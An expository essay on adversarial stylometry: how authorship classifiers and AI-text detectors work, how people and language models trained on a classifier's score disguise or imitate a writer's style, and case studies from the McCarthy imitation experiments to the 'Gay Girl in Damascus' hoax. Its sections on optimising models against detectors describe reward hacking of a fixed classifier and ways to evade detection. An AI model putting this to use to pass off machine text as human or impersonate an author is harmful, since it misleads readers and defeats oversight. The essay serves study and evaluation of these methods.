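# What adversarial stylometry teaches about training models against authorship classifiers

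## How authorship classifiers work, and two ways to satisfy one

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. It rests on the assumption that people differ fairly consistently in how they say the same thing, including in their small words, punctuation and sentence length. Historians have applied it to disputed plays and pamphlets, and lawyers have used it in courts in Britain and the United States.

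Adversarial stylometry is the study of attempts to mislead authorship classifiers. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) gave the field its name and divided manual attempts into two kinds. In obfuscation, a writer tries to hide their own style without aiming for any particular other author's. In imitation, a writer tries to get the text attributed to a chosen person. Researchers have since begun to train language models for similar ends, using the classifier's score as the training objective. A person or a model can get a good score either way, so the score alone doesn't show whether the writing came closer to a chosen author's style.

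### Counting small words

The standard example in stylometry is *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to determine who wrote those twelve by counting words.

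Some obvious measures failed to distinguish Hamilton from Madison. Their average sentence lengths are nearly identical, at 34.55 words in Hamilton's undisputed essays and 34.59 in Madison's. The rate of a word like "war" is unreliable evidence of authorship because it depends on whether the essay is about armies or voting. Function words worked much better. These are articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words that carry grammar more than meaning, and a writer uses them at a fairly steady rate across topics. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison wrote it about once in six thousand.

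One of the study's two methods multiplies the rate x of each chosen word in an essay by a weight w and adds the results: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Many later classifiers share this form. A high total suggests that Hamilton wrote the essay, and a low one suggests Madison. A word's weight is large if the two men's typical rates are far apart, and small if either man's rate varies widely between essays. Mosteller and Wallace used 48 papers of known authorship to choose 20 words from 117 and set their weights, then tested the formula on 48 others. The two men's average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first group and 4.5 on the second. The words marked beforehand as most likely to depend on topic lost nearly all their ability to separate the two men, while "upon" remained effective. Of the twelve disputed papers, eleven had scores on Madison's side and No. 55 scored near the middle.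 A fuller analysis using Bayes' theorem attributed all twelve to Madison.

Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, reanalyzed the same essays with modern tools. A small statistical model of function words again pointed to Madison, and it separated the two authors better than general-purpose representations from BERT, GPT and Llama.

When Time magazine reported the original finding, it asked half-jokingly whether Hamilton had written the papers and Madison had later crossed out "upon". But "upon" counted for about four times as much as any other word in the weighted formula, so an editor who knew that could have changed the score a lot while barely changing the prose.

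### From 557 counts to style embeddings

Stylometrists have no agreed set of features to count. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) points out that there is no single authoritative list even of function words, and that many researchers use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their texts. Writeprints-Static, a widely used larger set that Brennan and colleagues put together from an earlier system, has 557 features. Of these, 403 are function words and 59 are common sequences of two or three characters, which capture word endings and spelling habits that a list of whole words would miss. The rest are mostly frequencies of letters, digits, symbols, punctuation marks and parts of speech.

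Each text becomes a row of 557 numbers, and a standard program called a support vector machine finds the boundaries that best separate one author's rows from another's. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) rebuilt the system with minor substitutions. With forty candidate authors, 82.1% of its attributions were correct, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

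Counting requires somebody to decide in advance what to count. A style embedding leaves that to training: a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the training adjusts the network until texts by one author lie close together. Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, gives a clear recent instance. The network receives two texts by the same author along with many texts by other people. Writing s for the similarity of two lists, the quantity to minimise is

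−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ belongs to the same-author pair, each s₋ to a pair by different authors, and τ is a constant that sets how heavily the hardest cases count. The loss is small only when the same-author pair is clearly more alike than all the others. On fan fiction, Kirby's largest model judged 92.6% of pairs correctly from 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, and 95.2% from 1,024.

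It is harder to tell what an embedding has learned. Authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a network can lower its loss by grouping texts by topic. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared forty models on 96 datasets and found none that was best throughout. A style embedding called STAR scored 88 on pairs where topic could help and 58 on pairs where it could not, on a scale where guessing scores 50. CISR, which was trained on same-author pairs about different topics, fell less, from 79 to 66. A model trained against an embedding may therefore be able to earn part of its score by writing about the author's usual subjects.

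### Three tasks and one measure

Authorship attribution means choosing which of several candidates wrote a text. The set-up is usually closed, meaning the classifier always chooses someone on the list, even if the real author isn't on it. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author, normally by comparing a similarity score with a threshold. An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

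All authorship classifiers need enough text to work with. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey, gives a rule of thumb for English of several thousand words of known writing from each candidate and at least several hundred words in the text under investigation. Wang compares an author's style to a population mean. Any sample of the author's writing gives only an estimate of that style, and a short sample gives a poor estimate.

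The common measure for detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Suppose two human texts score 0.2 and 0.6 and two machine texts score 0.5 and 0.9, where higher means more machine-like. The machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 75%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A value far below 50% means that the detector usually rates machine texts as more human than real human ones. A model whose writing matched human writing exactly would bring the AUROC to 50%, so a model that drives it to 10% has overshot.

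### How a score becomes a reward

Training against a classifier is a loop. The language model writes several versions of a passage, the classifier scores each one, and an optimisation step alters the model to make the better-scoring versions more probable. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) did this with AI-text detectors in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, using a detector's "human-ness" score as the reward.

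Two training methods recur in this work. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the researcher takes two outputs for each prompt and labels the one with the higher classifier score as better. Training then raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, with both measured against the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model. The basic method uses only the order of the two scores, not the size of the gap between them.

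Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the scores themselves. If the model writes four versions and the classifier gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. The model becomes more likely to use the word choices in the last two versions and less likely to use those in the first two, in proportion to these numbers.

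Neither calculation contains any notion of good prose, and a model that chases a score for long enough may drift into nonsense. The usual brake is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It is the average, over the model's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes them than the reference model does. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL

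with β setting the price of moving away from the reference. GRPO usually has the penalty as a separate term; DPO builds it in through the comparison with the reference model. It does a decent job of keeping the text readable. It does not tell the model which way to move, though, and using one word several times too often is a fairly small move.

### Two texts with the same score

In a hypothetical example, a novelist uses "upon" 3 times and the semicolon 6 times per thousand words. A classifier built to recognise this novelist scores a text by doubling its rate of "upon" and adding its rate of semicolons, so the novelist's own work scores 12. A language model scores 2 before training, and two different training runs each raise its score to 12.

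| | The novelist | Model before training | After general imitation | After repeating "upon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "upon" per 1,000 words | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **Classifier score** | **12** | **2** | **12** | **12** |
| Average sentence length in words | 30 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Contractions per 1,000 words | 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The score doesn't use the bottom two rows. In the run that learned the novelist's habits generally, sentences are longer and contractions have almost disappeared. In the other run, the only change is that one word now appears nearly twice as often as the novelist would use it. The score would keep rising if the word were used even more. At 20 uses per thousand words, the text would score 41, more than three times the score of the novelist's own books.

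Stylistic fidelity is a match to the target author's writing habits that also shows on measures not used in training. Classifier exploitation is a better classifier score without a matching gain on independent measures of the target style. A model may do some of both, picking up some of an author's habits and exaggerating others, and how we classify the result depends partly on which independent measures we use.

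The classifier in the example is fixed. It doesn't change while the model trains against it, so the model can keep exploiting any weakness in it. The alternative is a discriminator, a classifier that the researcher keeps retraining to tell the model's current output from real examples. Once the model was writing "upon" 5.5 times per thousand words, a discriminator retrained on that output would treat a high rate of "upon" as a sign of a fake, and using the word so often would lower the model's score. The output would still lack semicolons, so adding them would still raise the score. With the best possible discriminator at every step, the model would have something to correct until its output fully matched the real examples. Actual discriminators fall short of that because they have limited data, and the model is under no pressure to correct the differences they miss.

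### Checking a score from outside

The easiest check is a held-out classifier, one that played no part in the optimisation. In the invented case, a classifier that measured sentence length and contractions would easily separate the two runs. But the result depends heavily on which classifier is used. Nicks and colleagues reported that their training also weakened detectors they had not trained against. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) re-examined that claim in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style* and found that a detector based on writing style still worked. Someone who had tried only the first kind of detector could have wrongly concluded that the training weakened detectors in general.

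Style embeddings with different names may still measure much the same thing. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compared six of them and found that the variation in each is spread over its main dimensions in a similar way, which it takes as a sign that they capture overlapping stylistic information. This evidence is indirect, since two embeddings could have similar profiles and still respond to different writing habits, but it is enough to make a pass on a second embedding less reassuring. A failure can also mislead if the held-out classifier is responding to topic rather than style.

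Pooling more text per author addresses a different problem, chance variation. In 500 words the novelist would write "upon" 1.5 times on average and the exploiting model 2.75 times, so a passage with three of them could easily come from either. In 10,000 words the expected counts are 30 and 55. If the novelist's count varies as rare events usually do, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, the gap is more than four standard deviations. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* describes the same effect in machine text that had passed as human when documents were tested one at a time. But with enough text, almost any consistent difference becomes visible, including a spelling convention or a preference for short paragraphs that no reader would count as a failure of style. The same test might even distinguish an author's early novels from their late ones. The separation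 between model and author therefore needs to be compared with the separation between batches of the author's real work.

Human readers can judge things that no list of features contains, such as whether a joke sounds like the author's. But Hamilton and Madison wrote in the same elaborate style and are hard to tell apart by eye, and few readers would notice 5.5 uses of "upon" where there should be 3. Close readers sometimes find such differences, as the historian Douglass Adair did when he told Mosteller and Wallace that "while" and "whilst" distinguished the two men. Most readers are more likely to respond to subject matter and famous mannerisms, which a crude imitation can supply in quantity, or to prefer the passage they enjoyed more. Their enjoyment reflects the passage's quality, which may have little to do with how much it sounds like the author.

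The remaining check is a control group of people who did the same writing task without trying to change their style. Without one, an effect of the task can be mistaken for an effect of the disguise. A classifier trained on someone's old essays may do badly on a new description of their neighbourhood even if they aren't hiding their style. In the replication by Wang and colleagues, with ten candidate authors, attribution was right 14% of the time for writers who obfuscated, 22% for those who imitated another author, and only 37% for the controls. The disguises still lowered accuracy relative to the controls, but by much less than a comparison with the classifier's usual performance would suggest.

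The difference between 37% and 22% is a rough estimate, because the control condition had only 21 writers and the imitation condition 17. A control group also mainly shows whether writers lost their own style, which they can do without sounding at all like the person they are imitating. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a control group is the same model with the same prompts and example texts, trained without the classifier's score. If that model comes just as close to the author, training with the score did not improve the imitation.

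## Amateur writers who hid their style or imitated Cormac McCarthy

The first systematic experiments on disguised writing used amateurs. In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt (2009) asked people to hide their style and then to write like the novelist Cormac McCarthy, and afterwards ran the essays through three attribution programs. The writers had one attempt at each task and never saw a classifier's score, so they had to rely on intuition to mislead the programs.

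### Two disguises in under an hour

Fifteen people took part, and the texts of twelve later became the public Brennan-Greenstadt corpus. Each participant submitted about 5,000 words of formal writing, such as school essays and reports for work. They then wrote a 500-word description of their neighbourhood for a friend who had never been there, while trying to hide their identity. For the imitation, they read 2,500 words of McCarthy's *The Road* and described their own day in his style, in the third person, starting from when they got out of bed. The obfuscation task always came first, because Brennan and Greenstadt worried that people who had just imitated McCarthy would do it again when asked only to hide their style. The disguised passages took about 30 to 40 minutes to write.

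The three programs measured quite different things. Signature, a free program, compared word lengths and the frequencies of letters and punctuation marks. A neural network used nine coarse measures, among them average sentence length, syllables per word and two readability scores. The third program looked at synonyms. For each word that a text shares with an author's known writing, it multiplies the frequency of the shared word, n, by the number of synonyms the word has in a lexical database, s, and adds up the products:

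match = Σ n × s

The idea is that choosing a word with synonyms, such as "verdant", reveals more about a writer than choosing a word that has no alternatives. The program ignores the 319 most common English words, so it leaves out most of the function words that distinguished Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

On ordinary writing, with two to five candidates, the three programs identified the right author 95%, 78.5% and about 92% of the time. On the obfuscated essays, they were roughly as accurate as guessing. Signature got 62.5% right with two candidates, but that was only five of eight essays, from four pairs of writers. On the imitations, the programs identified the true author less than 5% of the time on average. When McCarthy was among the candidates, they attributed 68% to 91% of the imitations to him, depending on the program.

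For their larger 2012 study, Brennan and colleagues recruited writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of the 100 submissions they received, they kept the 45 that followed the instructions. These make up the Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier work, typically from five documents. The two disguises were the same as before, except that the neighbourhood description was now meant to be part of a college application. The job took about an hour and paid three dollars, with a two-dollar bonus for careful work. The researchers replaced Signature with the 557-feature Writeprints-Static classifier and tested it on groups of 5 to 40 candidates, with 1,000 random groups of each size.

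Obfuscation again reduced the neural network and the synonym program to about chance. The 557-feature classifier stayed somewhat above chance, so the paper's main claim that obfuscation reduces the techniques to random guessing is a little too strong. The programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, though the 557-feature classifier was generally about half as likely as the other two to do so. Half of 67% is still about twice the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing among five participants and McCarthy.

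### What the writers changed

Many participants told the researchers afterwards that they had obfuscated by "dumbing down" their writing, with shorter sentences and fewer descriptive words. For McCarthy they had tried to be descriptive and grim. To check this, Brennan and colleagues compared the average value of each feature in the disguised texts, a, with its average in the same people's earlier writing, r:

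change = 100 × (a − r) / (r + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero. It also makes changes in rare features look smaller. A feature that doubles from 1 to 2 scores 50, while one that doubles from 9 to 18 scores 90.

The largest changes were in word length, sentence length, readability, and the use of personal pronouns, adjectives and verbs. In both kinds of disguise, the writers used shorter, simpler words and shorter sentences. When imitating McCarthy, they also used more personal pronouns and verbs.

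Brennan and colleagues attribute the extra pronouns to the task, which prescribed third-person narration, and the shorter sentences to McCarthy, who often writes short ones. The task does seem to explain the pronouns, and it probably explains the extra verbs too, because an account of someone's day describes people doing things more than most school essays and work reports do. The participants would likely have used more pronouns and verbs even if they had described their day in their normal style.

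The second explanation is less convincing because the writers had already shortened their sentences when hiding their style, before they imitated McCarthy. They may have simplified on purpose, as many of them said. But people may also write shorter sentences about their neighbourhood than in a term paper. Nobody in either study wrote an undisguised essay on the same subject, so the studies can't separate the two causes.

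Simplifying has a large effect on the neural network because so many of its nine measures depend on the same two habits. One of them is the Flesch-Kincaid readability score:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose a 500-word essay averages 25 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, which gives it a readability grade of about 13. If the writer uses shorter words and sentences, bringing the averages down to 12.5 words and 1.3 syllables, the grade drops below 5. That edit alone changes six of the nine measures: the grade, the other readability score, the sentence count, the character count and the two averages.

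### Did the imitations resemble McCarthy?

A writer who simplifies their prose will get closer to McCarthy on those measures without picking up much that a reader would recognise as his. The excerpt from *The Road* has fragments such as "Charred and limbless trunks of trees stretching away on every side", and its dialogue has no quotation marks. None of the nine measures directly counts fragments or missing quotation marks.

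The choice of candidates also favoured McCarthy. His sample was the only fiction, while everyone else's consisted of formal essays and reports. A third-person account of getting up and making breakfast differs from a term paper regardless of the writer, and the closest match among the samples was McCarthy's novel about two people's daily lives.

The synonym program's McCarthy sample was about 5,000 words long, and half of it was the excerpt that participants had just read, so borrowing a few of its gloomier words would have directly raised the match. This may be why the program did so well on ordinary writing but, in the first study, attributed 87.5% to 93.75% of the imitations to McCarthy. With common words removed, it mostly compares vocabulary, which depends heavily on subject.

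Juola and Vescovi (2011), in *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, re-tested the twelve published sets of essays with a much wider range of methods. They tried all 1,080 combinations of 15 kinds of feature, nine classification methods and eight ways of cleaning up the text. On average, these combinations identified the true author of 9.9% of the obfuscated essays, compared with 8.3% for guessing. They attributed 47.8% of the imitations to McCarthy, compared with 7.7% for guessing.

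When writers hid their style, experiments using sequences of three characters worked best, identifying the true author 21.3% of the time. Some of so many experiments will score well by luck, but 26 of the 28 best used this feature, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Juola and Vescovi suggest that writers can easily swap one word for another but have little control over their letter patterns. For example, an editor can reasonably ask an author to use American spelling, but not to keep the letter "e" below 10%.

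The results for the imitations depended strongly on what the program counted, and also on the classification method. One of the nine methods, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, attributed every imitation to McCarthy whichever feature it used, so its answers give no information about the texts. The last column below gives the averages without it.

| Feature counted | Imitations attributed to McCarthy | Without the method that always chose him |
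|---|---|---|
| Pairs of characters | 65% | 61% |
| Word lengths | 62% | 57% |
| Parts of speech | 59% | 54% |
| Single words | 57% | 52% |
| Sequences of three characters | 40% | 33% |
| Pairs of words | 29% | 20% |
| Sequences of three words | 14% | 3% |

The imitations resemble McCarthy's writing most in word lengths and letter pairs, and much less in how they combine words. This is roughly what one would expect if the writers had matched a few coarse counts. The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because each experiment used only the fifty most common items of its kind, and even a common three-word sequence may not occur in a 500-word essay. The programs that counted these sequences were also bad at finding the true authors, so they may have had too little data. Naive Bayes, another of the nine methods, attributed only 11% of the imitations to McCarthy across all the features,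 so the choice of method alone could move his share of the same twelve essays from 11% to 100%.

A small experiment by Juola (2012), in *Detecting Stylistic Deception*, compares the imitations with McCarthy's own prose more directly. Juola wanted to know whether a program can tell that a writer is disguising their style. For each essay by three of the writers, he used sequences of three characters to find the most similar text among the other nine writers' work and twelve passages of McCarthy. Each of the three imitations was most similar to another writer's disguised essay, not to a McCarthy passage. For one imitation, the six most similar texts were all disguised essays.

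Juola takes this to mean that people share an idea of what writing unlike their own sounds like. But the reason may be that the other disguised essays were about the same two subjects. Two accounts of an ordinary morning will share many words, and therefore many letter sequences, even if their styles differ. It's hard to say more from only three imitations, though one might expect an imitation that had captured most of McCarthy's style to land near his prose at least once.

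These texts probably matched McCarthy on a few broad features, partly because the writers simplified their prose and partly because the task steered them toward those features. Some may have been better imitations, since Brennan and Greenstadt noticed that participants varied a lot in skill, and neither study asked readers to compare the essays with *The Road*. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that prompting a language model to impersonate someone isn't enough to get past authorship verification.

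The writers in both studies wrote their essays without tuning them to a program, so every program was a strictly held-out classifier. A large share of the imitations passed anyway. Keeping a classifier out of the optimisation protects against text that exploits its particular weaknesses, but it does not help if the classifier responds to short sentences and the writer has some other reason to produce them.

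### The same experiment with a control group

Wang and colleagues re-ran the 2012 analysis on the original texts and got similar results. They then repeated the experiment with new participants and fixed two problems in its design. In the original, everyone hid their style when writing on one topic and imitated McCarthy on another, so the effect of the instruction could not be separated from the effect of the topic. The original also had no control group that wrote without disguising their style.

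The new writers also came from Mechanical Turk, in the spring of 2019, and again supplied about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing. Each then wrote one essay of about 500 words describing their neighbourhood for a college application. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions. Of the 65 writers in the analysis, 21 got no further instruction, 27 had to hide their style, and 17 had to imitate McCarthy after reading the excerpt. These essays and the earlier samples form the Riddell-Juola corpus.

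The table shows the share of essays for which a 552-feature rebuild of the 557-feature classifier identified the true author. The last column is for the undisguised essays after a computer translated them into Japanese and back. The imitation group was too small for tests with 20 candidate authors.

| Candidates | Guessing | Undisguised | Imitation | Obfuscation | Translated via Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
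| 5 | 20% | 48.9% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 34.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 36.6% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 23.6% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 32.3% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 20.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 30.2% | – | 4.3% | 19.6% |

Even on the undisguised essays, the classifier was far less accurate than on the original corpus, where it reached 82.1% with forty candidates. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured that 82.1%. They used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the earlier writing into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until they had tested every part. A writer's 6,500 words made about 13 passages, usually from around five documents, so the test passage would often come from the same document as some of the training passages. The classifier could then match them by subject as well as by style.

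The control group allows a rough split of the fall in accuracy that the original studies measured:

old writing − disguised essay = (old writing − undisguised essay) + (undisguised essay − disguised essay)

The first bracket is the effect of the new task, and the second is the effect of the disguise. With ten candidates, the second bracket is 23 percentage points for obfuscation and 15 for imitation. The first is at least 45 points if we take 82.1% as a low estimate for old writing. The 82.1% comes from different people, so the subtraction is rough, but the result suggests that most of the original drop would have happened without any disguise.

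For someone who only wants to stay anonymous, it doesn't matter whether a classifier fails because they disguised their style or because they wrote a different kind of text. A whistleblower whose earlier writing is all quarterly reports gets some protection just from the change of genre.

Compared with the control group, obfuscation still worked well, bringing the classifier slightly below chance with 20 candidates. The evidence for imitation is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison, but they calculated them over 1,000 randomly drawn groups of candidates, and those groups reuse the same few people. (There are only 21 ways to choose 20 writers out of 21.) If we count people instead, the classifier with 20 candidates identified the equivalent of about six of the 21 undisguised writers and one of the 27 obfuscators, a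 gap that would rarely arise by luck. With 15 candidates, it identified about seven of the 21 undisguised writers and three of the 17 imitators, which could quite easily be luck.

Imitation also misled this classifier more than obfuscation did in the original data, but less in the new data. Wang and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the skill of Mechanical Turk workers varies a lot, and it may be easier to write like McCarthy about one's day in the third person than about one's neighbourhood. The second reason fits the suspicion that the narrative task itself helped imitators mislead the classifier, since imitation lost its advantage once everyone had to describe a neighbourhood. But the participants changed along with the task, and 17 imitators are too few to settle the question.

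The most interesting number from the original studies, the 67% rate of attribution to McCarthy, still has no control. The replication by Wang and colleagues reports how often the classifier found the true author, but not how often it would have picked McCarthy. A control would need people to narrate their day in the third person without imitating anyone. If a program attributed, say, 50% of those essays to McCarthy, the attempt to imitate him would account for only 17 of the 67 percentage points.

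### Translating a text there and back

The last column of the table comes from round-trip translation, in which a program translates a text into another language and then back. The writer doesn't have to do anything, and the program has no target style.

In 2012 Brennan and colleagues tested the method on passages from the smaller corpus and concluded that it didn't work. They used Google's and Microsoft's translation services to translate the passages into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. Google's translation through Japanese reduced the neural network's accuracy from 65.9% to 44.4%. The synonym program's accuracy barely changed, from 84.5% to 84.8%, as one would expect of a program that mainly compares vocabulary. The translations were also often bad. One of McCarthy's characters says "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", and after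 translation through both languages this began "You are dead, that there always is set".

By the time of the replication, Google had moved to neural machine translation, and the results were much more readable. Wang and colleagues found that the meaning usually survived, especially in simple and grammatical sentences. Some short sentences came back word for word, so translation did nothing to disguise them. The program also copied the misspelling "optomistic" unchanged, which could give away a writer who habitually makes that mistake, and it turned "footbal" into "foot bales". With ten candidates, translating into Japanese and back lowered attribution accuracy from 36.6% to 23.6%. German lowered it to 26.5%, and using both languages lowered it to only 28.9%, so adding a second language didn't help.

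Wang and colleagues conclude that translation deserves another look, although the drop they found is no larger than the one in 2012. The neural network lost about 21 points in 2012, while the 557-feature classifier lost 13 in the replication. The programs and the translation systems differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Much of the change in verdict comes from what each study compared translation with. In 2012, translation was the only disguise that kept the same subject and task, since the researchers translated passages people had already written. The measured effect of the manual disguises included the change of subject as well as the change in style, which made translation look weak by comparison.

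In the replication, all the disguises started from the same baseline. Machine translation through Japanese made writers almost as hard to identify as imitating McCarthy did, with identification accuracy of 23.6% after translation and 21.5% after imitation.

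## Skilled imitation: literary pastiche, a hoax blog and undercover police

The amateurs who imitated McCarthy had under an hour and no practice. Professional writers, a hoaxer who kept up a false identity for years, and police officers who take over someone else's online conversations all have more time and stronger reasons to imitate well. Their successes and failures give a better idea of which parts of another person's style people can learn.

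### A third Alice book

The novelist Gilbert Adair wrote *Alice Through the Needle's Eye* as a sequel to Lewis Carroll's two Alice books. It is a pastiche, meaning that it imitates Carroll's style. In *Authorship attribution and pastiche*, Somers and Tweedie (2003) compared it with the originals using several measures, most of them based on vocabulary.

One was Yule's K, which measures how much a text repeats its words. If N is the number of words in the text and V(m) is the number of different words that occur exactly m times,

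K = 10,000 × [Σ m² V(m) − N] / N²

This is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same word. Another measure was Orlov's Z, which estimates vocabulary richness from a model of word frequencies. Both measures separated Adair from Carroll. But Z also separated Carroll's two books from each other, so a difference in Z isn't good evidence of a different author.

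Two further methods gave different but compatible results. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of word frequencies on which texts differ most, without using any information about who wrote them. The main differences it found were unrelated to authorship. Discriminant analysis uses the authors' names to find the differences that best separate their texts, and it distinguished the pastiche from the originals. Adair's word use differs from Carroll's, but the texts differ more in other ways.

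The weighted cusum test failed to distinguish Adair from Carroll in most cases. The test tracks a simple habit, such as the use of very short words, from sentence to sentence and checks whether the rate changes between texts. Somers and Tweedie asked whether the failure meant that the pastiche was good or that the technique was faulty. Statisticians had already questioned cusum methods, so the second explanation is quite plausible. To help decide, they ran similar comparisons on another children's story from Carroll's time and on other work by both men, since a test that can't tell Carroll from an unrelated writer can't show that Adair imitated him well.

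Plasek (2014), in *Incommensurability?*, objects that the question mixes up attribution and pastiche. Attribution works best on habits that authors don't control, while a pastiche depends on features that readers recognise. *Alice Through the Needle's Eye* could therefore be an excellent pastiche and still be easy to attribute to Adair. Craig, in *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies*, likewise says that authorship research avoids perceptible features where possible and works at a level "where imitation or deliberate variation can be ruled out". That assumption is reasonable for a novelist who works by ear, but less safe for an imitator who knows which features the classifier counts.

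### Recognising an imitation

A classifier may detect that a text is disguised even if it can't identify the author. Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012), in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, trained classifiers to sort passages into ordinary writing, obfuscation and imitation. They used a 68-writer version of the extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus and compared three sets of features. The largest had 707 Writeprints-type features. The second had 20 features from research on lying, such as sentence length, pronouns, and words that express certainty or emotion. The third had the nine coarse measures from the 2009 neural network.

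The table gives F-measures, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages labelled as imitations that really are imitations, and recall is the share of all imitations that the classifier finds. For imitations, the 707-feature classifier had a precision of 87.2% and a recall of 82.9%, which give an F-measure of 85%.

| Feature set | Imitation | Obfuscation | All passages |
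|---|---|---|---|
| 707 Writeprints features | 85% | 89.5% | 96.6% |
| 20 lying features | 75.3% | 59.9% | 92% |
| 9 coarse measures | 48% | 43% | 89% |

The last column overstates how well the classifiers detect disguised writing, because nearly nine-tenths of the passages were ordinary writing, which all three recognised easily. The nine coarse measures score 89% overall even though they miss more than half of the disguised passages. The scores for imitation and obfuscation are more informative, and the large feature set is still clearly the best on both.

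It is less clear what the large feature set detected, because each disguise still had its own assignment, which a classifier could recognise instead of the style. Afroz and colleagues rejected this explanation because features that don't depend on content did as well as those that do, and because most of the best features were function words. But the assignment affected even the function words, which weakens their argument. The words that best identified obfuscation include "near", "theres", "lots" and "tons", which are natural in a description of a neighbourhood. Those that best identified imitation include "she", "he", "herself", "beneath" and "underneath", which suit a third-person account of someone getting out of bed.

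The same researchers also tested better imitators. They collected 18 winning entries from a Hemingway imitation contest and 15 from a Faulkner one, along with 16 passages from each novelist's books. Most of the contest entries were by professional writers, who chose their own subjects.

A classifier trained only on real passages by McCarthy, Hemingway and Faulkner then assigned each imitation to one of the three. The success rates were 84% for Hemingway, 67% for Faulkner and 47% for the amateurs' imitations of McCarthy, compared with 33% for guessing. Afroz and colleagues label these figures as precision, so they may measure how many of the passages assigned to each novelist were imitations of him, not how many imitations of him were assigned correctly. Yet when the researchers trained a classifier on both real passages and contest entries, it distinguished the two with an overall F-measure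 of 87.4%.

These results are compatible because the two classifiers did different tasks. To pass the first, a piece only had to be closer to Hemingway than to Faulkner or McCarthy, and a few strong mannerisms may be enough for that. The second classifier was trained on imitations and could use any consistent difference between them and the originals. Some of those differences were probably obvious, since many winning entries were comic. One Hemingway hero shoots "nine penguins", and a Faulkner entry is about Piglet from *Winnie-the-Pooh*. With only 33 imitations, it's hard to know how much the second classifier relied on the jokes and how much on the prose.

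When Afroz and colleagues applied the detector trained on the amateurs' work to the contest entries, it labelled only 57.1% of them as imitations. They suggest that the detector may have learned to recognise imitations of McCarthy in particular, that the winners were more skilled, or that part of its original success came from topic. If the target is known, they recommend training on imitations of that target. A discriminator in model training learns from imitations of its target in much the same way.

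### A disguise kept up for years

Thomas MacMaster, a 40-year-old American man, wrote the blog "A Gay Girl in Damascus" while posing as Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian writing about politics and daily life in Syria. News organisations published email interviews with "Amina", though nobody had met or spoken to her. When a supposed cousin announced that Syrian police had abducted Amina, her supporters began looking for her and the hoax collapsed.

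MacMaster had been practising since early 2006 by posting in an online group about alternate history, both under his own name and as Amina. Afroz and colleagues ran an attribution test on these posts, and it didn't attribute any of Amina's to MacMaster. Her posts had more capital letters and more modal verbs, such as "can" and "might", while his had longer sentences with more adjectives and adverbs.

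The blog gave a different result. The candidates this time were MacMaster, "Amina" (based on her writing in the group), and MacMaster's wife, Britta Froelicher, whom people had also suspected. The classifier attributed 54% of the blog posts to MacMaster, ten posts to Froelicher, and the rest to "Amina". Afroz and colleagues conclude that a disguise is difficult to maintain in the long term.

That may be right, but MacMaster had also moved from a discussion group to a political blog, and the change of genre alone could have disturbed the attributions. If his disguise was slipping, the share attributed to him should have risen as the blog went on, but the study reports only the total. The test also required MacMaster to be among the three candidates, so an investigator who had never heard of him couldn't have run it.

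The detector of disguised writing didn't help. It classified every group post as ordinary writing, whether MacMaster had written it as himself or as Amina, and it flagged only 14% of the blog posts, which was below its error rate. Afroz and colleagues think that a long deception resembles fiction, because the writer has time to develop a voice and edit the text. A simpler explanation is that the detector had learned from descriptions of neighbourhoods and accounts of ordinary mornings, which are unlike a blog about Syrian politics. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

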